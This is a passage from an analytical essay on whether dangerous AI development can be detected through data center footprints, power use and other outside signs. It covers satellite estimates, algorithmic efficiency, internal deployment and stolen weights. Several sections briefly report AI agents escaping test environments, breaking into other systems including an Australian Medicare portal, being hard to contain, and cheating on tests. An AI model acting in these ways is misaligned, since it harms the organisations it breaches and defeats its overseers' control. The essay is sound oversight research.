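The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers could see few or no cooling towers at the North zone buildings, so these probably did not hold AI chips, which use far more power for their size than ordinary servers. The remaining four buildings had dense cooling equipment and an estimated 286 MW of IT capacity.

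Cottier and Bye also wanted to know which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording. Along with finished building work and parked cars, these clues suggested that three of the four buildings were in use. Structural completion alone would have been a poor guide to whether a building was running. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists one building as structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026.

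To convert power into a chip count, the researchers assumed that Huawei had filled about 76% of the racks, a rate reported for the wider district, and that the chips were sold about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100e. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower bound. They think the estimate is plausible because it would account for 11% of all the 910Cs available by August 2026, though this shows only that the number is not absurd.

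Even so, the estimate is precise enough to answer the question they asked. They found that Colossus 2 had about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. Epoch AI later listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents. By that figure, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, even at the top of Horinger's estimated range.

Horinger was easy to find, however. It is Huawei's flagship site, officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and the local government announced a completion filing for one of the buildings. The study is good evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese data center they already know about, but weak evidence that they would find one its owner was trying to hide.

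### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After an update on 23 November, it listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of capacity on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

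The missing half may not be hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

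Open sources cover China thinly. Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to what open sources can verify. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) describe a database that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to customers, which covers more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 GW of capacity for AI and other uses. They also report that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can see that capacity.

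Finding a data center does not always reveal who is using it, because AI companies often rent computing under secret agreements. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger. It describes the site's chips as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A smallpox searcher who found a rash had also found the patient, but someone who finds this data center still has to learn whose project it is running.

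### How the footprint does on the four tests

Sensitivity is probably very high for new sites of around 1 GW, at least in the United States. Epoch AI's 46% figure does not measure sensitivity, because it counts chips rather than projects and depends on how much one research group has examined. A government with its own satellites and access to utility records could find more. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from announcements and news reports, which a secretive owner would try to prevent, so its record is weak evidence of the footprint's sensitivity for covert projects.

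The footprint has good specificity for data centers and, where the cooling is dense enough, for AI data centers. It has almost no specificity for dangerous AI, because training and inference look the same from above. Anyone who treated a large footprint as a case of dangerous AI would have to investigate all 99 sites, most of which their owners have never tried to hide.

A new gigawatt site gives earlier warning than smallpox, usually by a year or more, but it does so only once. A company that already has 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, at the efficiency assumed earlier, without clearing land, applying for a permit or installing new fans. Sites big enough for this are also becoming more common. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

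Data centers leave a better record than smallpox did in one respect, because satellite companies keep old images that still show a building after its owner demolishes it. Epoch AI used such images to reconstruct the history of Horinger back to 2023. The Federation of American Scientists adds that images of the foundations may even show how many rows of racks the builders planned. Satellite images do not show which models the owner later trained there.

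## The view that more efficient algorithms will make dangerous development invisible

Monitors can recognise a frontier data center by its cooling equipment only while frontier AI needs so many chips. The smallpox virus caused much the same rash in 1977 as in 1967, so searchers never had to relearn what to look for. AI developers, by contrast, keep reducing the hardware needed for a given result. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, a dangerous project could eventually fit into an ordinary company's server room with no signs visible to outsiders.

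Costs have fallen this way before. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Some of the saving came from cheaper chips and the rest from better methods. Costs probably have much further to fall. The think tank CSIS points out in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that the human brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently require megawatts.

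### The arithmetic of a shrinking footprint

Let P₀ be the power a project needs today to reach the dangerous capability in a training run of a given length. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises each year, and e the factor by which chips' performance per watt rises. After t years the project needs

P(t) = P₀ / (a × e)^t

Suppose the capability now takes a 150 MW site, about the size of xAI's Colossus 1, and monitors start to miss sites below 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that satellite surveillance might begin to fail at roughly that size. To reach it, the project's power needs have to fall by a factor of 15, which takes ln 15 ÷ ln(a × e) years, where a is the yearly efficiency gain from better methods and e is the yearly gain from better chips. If a is 3 and e is 1.6, that is about 1.7 years. Over that time, better methods cut the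 number of operations by a factor of 6.7, and better chips cut the power for each operation by a factor of 2.25. After another 1.7 years, the project would need less than 0.7 MW.

A covert project might be limited to the chips it already has, especially if an agreement restricts chip sales. With a = 3 and no better chips, the power needed falls to 10 MW in about 2.5 years. An agreement might also slow research on algorithms and chips. At illustrative rates of a = 1.5 and e = 1.06, the same fall takes about 5.8 years.

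A developer willing to train for longer can shorten all these periods. The 150 MW project could run at 50 MW immediately if it trained for three times as long. At the first pair of rates, the power it needs would then fall to 10 MW in only about a year.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency has risen

Nobody can observe the rate of algorithmic progress directly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes the two usual ways of estimating it. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute fell. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. Both methods need each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. They also need a measure of capability that works for years, but most benchmarks become too easy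 well before then.

For some time, the standard estimate was that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. It came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. The paper covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

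The study also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Companies with better methods may have trained larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the methods from that of the compute. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower, or much faster.

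Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability by an average of ten benchmarks. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 60-fold a year, using a weighted average across capability levels, or 16-fold using the median. For the following year, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

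The results ranged from about twofold a year at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on LessWrong took this as evidence that the method was unreliable, and also suspected that two models trained with an unusual amount of compute had inflated the result. Scher removed both models and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the second objection. The commenter expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, which Scher also thought quite likely.

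Ho now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold, and with e still at 1.6, the fall from 150 MW to 10 MW would take about a year. It would take 2.3 years at twofold and seven and a half months at fiftyfold. Footprints would therefore shrink even at the lower estimates, but the higher estimates leave less time to respond.

These estimates may overstate how fast the total footprint shrinks. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to inference. A covert developer might therefore train a model on modest hardware but need far more to run many copies of it.

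### Whether small projects get the same gains

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues left scale-dependent gains out of their main model because their data suggested they were negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and concluded that scale-dependent gains made up most of the progress.

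One research team trained small language models, removing recent improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of neural network that researchers used for text before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested improvements still left the total below 100 times. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

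The team then compared LSTMs and Transformers at different scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data.

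Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute much more than those with little. They think that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

That is little comfort to anyone worried about a covert project, because the small scales in these experiments are far below what such a project could reach. One H100 running at 40% of its peak rate performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds. In about a year it could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale at which the team found the large gains. A 10 MW site could perform several hundred times that much in about a month. A developer with such a site would be small by the industry's standards but would have had nearly all the benefit of both changes.

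Some efficiency gains grow with scale, which could even make a dangerous capability easier to hide. Transformers save the largest share of compute at high levels of performance, and a dangerous capability presumably requires high performance. Another discovery like the transformer could cut the hardware needed for that capability by a large factor at once.

If most past progress came from two discoveries, however, nobody can count on a steady threefold gain every year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a third method, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word. As developers scale up Transformers that use it, these models appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so the yearly gain is zero. A developer who already uses modern methods may therefore see no further gain,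 even if the historical rate is impressive.

The experiments have serious limits. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the main result extrapolates over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho finds scale dependence plausible but notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

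Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports his point about data. Its authors compared model designs from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and training data from a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit to a 2025 collection filtered by an AI classifier. Most of the gain came from the data, although the authors call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. A small project can download an openly published data set as easily as a large one. It would have more trouble getting the private data that, according to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on.

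Limits on compute might also slow the search for better methods. Some improvements show their value only in large training runs, so researchers without large computers could overlook them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If an agreement limited everyone to small computers, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on them.

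### Why the first dangerous system may still appear at a large site

Better algorithms also help large developers. Pilz and colleagues base their argument on this, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They model performance as a function of spending on training compute, with the curve rising over time. As it rises, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

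Pilz and colleagues give the example of three developers with different budgets and a new "Capability X" that nobody can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the largest developer gets there first, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the largest developer is well beyond it. They therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, whose data centers are the easiest to see.

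The same formula gives a rough estimate of the warning time. If a dangerous capability first appears at a 1 GW site, the power it needs must fall 100-fold before a 10 MW project can reach it. That takes 2.9 years if a = 3 and e = 1.6, or 1.7 years if a = 10 with e unchanged. Governments could use that time to prepare defences.

The largest developers have lengthened their lead by increasing their spending much faster than others and by ceasing to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. A covert project outside these companies would often have to use older methods or wait for a leak.

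But a head start does not stop later projects, which would be smaller and harder to detect than the first. The leader might use its better model to defend against them, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before those projects could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere. In biology, even a very capable model might not find cures for toxins designed with a weaker one.

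A group could also acquire dangerous AI without a large site. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 from the same year, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. A group could also avoid training on a large scale by stealing the weights of a large model, or by downloading them if the developer had released them.

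The argument assumes that the largest developers keep advancing, so it is weakest under a treaty that caps capability, the kind of agreement monitors would most want to enforce. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest developers' lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, because followers catch up while the leaders barely improve. The treaty would impose such a ceiling by law. Large, law-abiding developers would stop at the limit while the compute needed to pass it kept falling. A small covert project could then build the first system beyond the limit, with no earlier example at a visible site to warn anyone.

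### DeepSeek and distillation

The best-known evidence that frontier AI can be cheap came from DeepSeek. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people concluded that a frontier model now cost only a few million dollars. According to CSIS, the technical paper on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, reported 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour.

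The project was nearly invisible by that measure. Two thousand chips could have done the work in 58 days. They would have drawn about 3 MW at 1.45 kW per chip, the rate for xAI's H100s in Atlanta.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the reported cost of training V3. If each chip drew as much power as an H100 in Atlanta, together they would need about 70 MW. DeepSeek used its hardware for experiments as well as final training runs, and the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues that pricing a model by its final run alone is misleading.

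High-Flyer had not hidden its interest in hardware either. By mid-2022 it was one of only five Chinese companies with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips available. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about its growing stock in interviews in 2023. Yet few people in the West outside the field had heard of DeepSeek in mid-2024. As with smallpox on India's trains, the sign was visible, but the people who needed to know had not taken it in.

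CSIS thinks the low cost should not have surprised anyone, because it fitted existing efficiency trends. R1 was roughly as good as the best American models of mid-2024, so DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders, as the access effect predicts. American companies spent their own savings on better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies usually respond to greater efficiency by spending more on training.

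A secret project that has to invent its methods needs something closer to DeepSeek's full 50,000 chips, because it has to test its ideas and most of them will fail. The 3 MW figure may be nearer the truth for a project that copies a published recipe, since it can skip many of those experiments. DeepSeek published much of its own recipe, and outside researchers soon reproduced some of the results.

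Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further reduces the compute a follower needs. In Ho's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the two models together took more than BERT alone. Estimates of algorithmic progress often leave out the larger model's compute too, so they don't show that the small model's efficiency depends on somebody else's large one.

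Distillation therefore has an access effect but little performance effect. It can bring a covert project close to the level of an existing model, but Ho notes that it does not let developers go beyond the frontier for the same compute. Anyone who wanted to build the first dangerous model would still need large-scale training, at a site that would be easy to see. Once that model existed, though, anyone who could copy its outputs could skip that training, and their projects might not be easy to see.

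### Whether AI speeds up the research

Estimates of algorithmic progress so far mostly describe work by human researchers. AI now does a growing share of that work, and the rate of progress could rise if it finds better methods faster than people do.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4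 times when METR includes models from other companies.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

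METR measured how fast capability rises, so its result has to be converted into a value for a, the yearly growth factor for algorithmic efficiency. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make a 13.8-fold gain in effective compute. If capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace takes a gain of 13.8², or about 190-fold a year. If compute still grows 4.6-fold, a has to rise from 3 to about 41. With METR's lower figure, a 1.4-fold speedup, a would be about 9. The fall from 150 MW to 10 MW would then take eight months if a is 41, or a year if a is 9, instead of 1.7 years.

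This is a rough conversion, and it may not apply to small projects. Anthropic has far more computing power than a 10 MW site, both for running AI assistants and for testing their ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A covert team would have to divide its few chips among assistants, experiments and the final training run, or wait for the large companies' discoveries to leak.

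AI also seems to be much better at helping researchers than at replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents make progress where success is easy to check but not on open-ended research.

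These results are compatible with METR's. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can speed up a team without coming up with the team's best ideas. AI can therefore reduce the number of engineers a small covert project needs sooner than it can supply original methods.

The decline could become much faster if AI improved the algorithms that make AI better. Each round of improvement would lead to a larger one if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubled efficiency. According to Ho, published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. He is inclined to doubt that the process would run away, because he expects a shortage of compute to slow it, but he does not rule it out.

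### How long an agreement could last

In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. Neither trusts the other, so the arrangement has to work even if both try to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that once "academic-grade hardware" is enough to train a dangerous AI, such deals "become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

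He concludes that the two countries would have to get what they wanted from the agreement within a few decades. He thinks that some cheap measures could slow the spread of better chips and algorithms, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

By the formula, academic-grade hardware could be enough to develop a dangerous model in less than a few decades. Suppose that hardware means 100 H100s, drawing about 145 kilowatts, and a dangerous model now takes a 1 GW site. At a = 3 and e = 1.6, the power requirement falls to 145 kilowatts in 5.6 years. At the slowed rates of 1.5 and 1.06, it takes 19 years. For an agreement to last 30 years, algorithms and chips together could improve by no more than about 34% a year.

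More efficient algorithms would defeat some kinds of monitoring before others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties and favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Inspectors who already know where a chip is can keep monitoring it, however few chips a dangerous project needs.

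## The view that buildings and power are the wrong signs to watch

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to work out what it is being used for. From outside, a data center looks much the same whether it is answering chatbot users, training a harmless model or training a dangerous one. On this view, buildings and power use are signs of capacity but only weak signs of danger. Monitors who watch them will find every large AI company, but they won't learn which companies, if any, are doing something the monitors should stop.

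### A sign that every large developer shows

How much a sign tells anyone depends on how much more often it appears in real cases than in other cases. Doctors measure this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Multiplying the odds before finding a sign by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after finding it. Suppose one of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hosts a dangerous project. All 99 have large cooling plants, so among these sites a cooling plant has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero as a sign of the project. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds for any one site stay at 1 to 98, however carefully monitors measure its fans.

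The footprint still helps monitors narrow all the buildings in the world down to 99, but it can't take them any further. Smallpox teams had much better odds once they had a suspected case, since about three in ten of the specimens from Somalia in 1977 contained the virus.

A site's use can also change without any building work. The owner of 100,000 H100s could spend three days on a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and serve chatbot users for the rest of the year, and a photograph of the site would show the same fans on any day. Even if the site drew twice its usual power during the run, its electricity use for the year would rise by less than 1%.

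An observer who knew that a site was training a model still would not know whether the model was dangerous. Two runs of the same size on the same chips use the same power, and the danger depends on the data, the methods and the resulting model, which the observer cannot see from outside.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use new models themselves before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Acharya and Delaney, points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spent months inside their companies before release. Part of that time goes to safety testing, which Acharya and Delaney welcome. But a company whose model speeds up AI research also has a commercial reason not to share it with competitors. They therefore expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and think companies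 may never release some of their most important systems.

A model's release is a sign because it lets anyone test what the model can do. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal deployment "generates no such signals", and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls internally deployed systems the least transparent to the research community and acknowledges having little information about how companies use them. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release does not adequately manage their risks, because a model can be dangerous before it is released.

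Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

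These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Still, the companies have demonstrated some of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the companies release less, outsiders will have fewer chances to see how far the technology has advanced.

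Anthropic has described one such model. Its August risk report, covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), said that staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, but the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The company was also less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. So even people with full access to a model can have trouble judging how capable it is.

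Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to mention it, and other developers may be less forthcoming. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese developers might well have very strong models that they keep private. He was speculating, but a satellite image of Horinger couldn't show whether he was right.

### What it took to look inside Anthropic

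METR's study of Anthropic shows how much access an outsider needs to answer a question about a company's progress, even when the company cooperates. The study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, the compute used in each area, its internal models' benchmark scores and its forecasts for a future model.

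None of that is visible from outside. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could have attributed the recent progress to a single jump with Mythos, and that the acceleration METR found is clear only when internal models are included. The size of Anthropic's data centers would not have shown the acceleration either, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

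Readers of METR's report have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say only that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a real risk if the report describes better training methods. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. That check would have addressed how the company uses its chips, which observers can't see from outside a data center.

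Anthropic's public account had also been incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

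### Incidents that outsiders heard about late

Outsiders also depend on developers to report when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a short piece in the journal Science, the security researcher Holz credits the companies for coming forward but writes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

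The delay can last for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to a November article in the Australian magazine Information Age on the country's planned response. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a government that hears of an AI incident two to four months afterwards is in a much worse position than the smallpox staff in Merca, who heard about Maalin four days after his rash appeared. Measuring the power drawn by OpenAI's data centers would not have helped, because the agent's work there would have looked like any other inference.

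All of this happened at companies whose names and main data centers are public knowledge. Governments already knew from the physical footprint where to ask questions, but they lacked either the authority to demand answers or the people to check them. Internal deployment is therefore better evidence that the footprint is insufficient as a sign than that it is useless. The evidence against it would be stronger if the models had come from a developer nobody had been watching.

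### Capability added after the main training run

Buildings and power are most informative if capability depends on the size of the main training run, but developers now add a good deal of capability afterwards. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. Mills describes it as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. It also makes models better at cheating on the tests if cheating earns a higher score.

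Such additions can require much less hardware than the original run. If someone already had a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and could teach it a dangerous skill with 1% as much compute, a thousand H100s could finish the job in about three days, drawing about 1.5 megawatts. A monitor who looks only for sites big enough to train the model from scratch would miss a site this small. The true share could be far higher or lower than 1%, depending on the skill.

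Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute for each answer, so that the model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) say that capability is coming to depend less on training compute and more on compute used this way.

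A data center's owner can use more computing on each answer without adding chips. If a data center that produces a million ordinary answers at once used 10,000 times as much computing on each, the same chips could produce a hundred. Power use and cooling would stay about the same, but the hundred answers might include work that no member of the public could get from the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public can. He gave the number in a social media post, so it is better read as "vastly more" than as an estimate.

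Rules that rely on training compute have the same problem. The change doesn't alter the model's weights, so its training compute stays the same and the model remains on the same side of any legal threshold.

### Copies that need no training run

Each new smallpox patient developed a rash, so searchers could follow the disease from one patient to the next. An AI model takes a large site to train, but anyone who gets the weights can run another copy without repeating the training.

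One copy of a model needs little hardware, as a rough calculation shows. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each could hold the model, with some room for its working data. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as 23 American homes. That is about 0.2% of the 10 MW at which satellite surveillance might begin to fail.

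Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued this makes a model harder to keep safe. The developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this loss of control as the main attraction, because it stops any single company from deciding who uses AI and how. Critics of the closed labs add that these companies stand to gain from rules that hold back their open competitors. Neither argument affects how hard it is to count the copies.

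Thieves could steal the weights of models that companies have not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that training a frontier model cost close to $1 billion in 2025 and required chips that the United States tries to keep from its rivals, so stealing a finished model could be much more attractive than building one. The best target would be an unreleased model, since waiting for the release would leave the thief months behind.

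Security at AI developers has been uneven. A 2024 framework from the research organisation RAND sets out five levels of protection, from level 1, which is enough to stop hobbyists, to level 5, which is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. In 2025 Google said it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with level 2. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The essay does not say that anyone took the model weights in either case, so these are examples of weak security, not of successful theft.

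Even if a model's spread leaves no mark, hardware limits what a copy can do. Two servers can run the model, but they can't use 10,000 times the usual computing on each answer or keep thousands of copies working on a research project. Bollinger and colleagues think that stolen weights will matter less as more of the capability comes from computing at the time of use. If they are right, two parts of the case against physical signs conflict. A thief needs little hardware and is very hard to find when capability depends mostly on the weights, but has to have a large site or rent computing from someone else when it depends mostly on the compute behind each answer.

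Renting would leave traces with the supplier. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, who were most confident in monitoring network traffic to the companies that run frontier models for customers, because there are only a few of them. The researchers also warn that outsiders see less as systems move from the cloud to users' own machines. The companies own many of the most revealing records, such as logs of what a model did. The researchers had no confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control to test their methods on.

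### A meter that can tell training from inference

People who still favour physical signs can reply that the problem is partly distance. A satellite can't distinguish training from inference, but an instrument at the site might. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested in simulation whether a single power meter could distinguish them.

Power use during training rises and falls regularly because thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then they all exchange results before starting the next round. Power is high while the chips calculate and falls by about 30% during the exchange. A round takes about a second, so a meter on the building's supply records a rise and fall about once a second. When the same chips serve users, power rises and falls irregularly because requests arrive at irregular times and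 the software keeps regrouping them.

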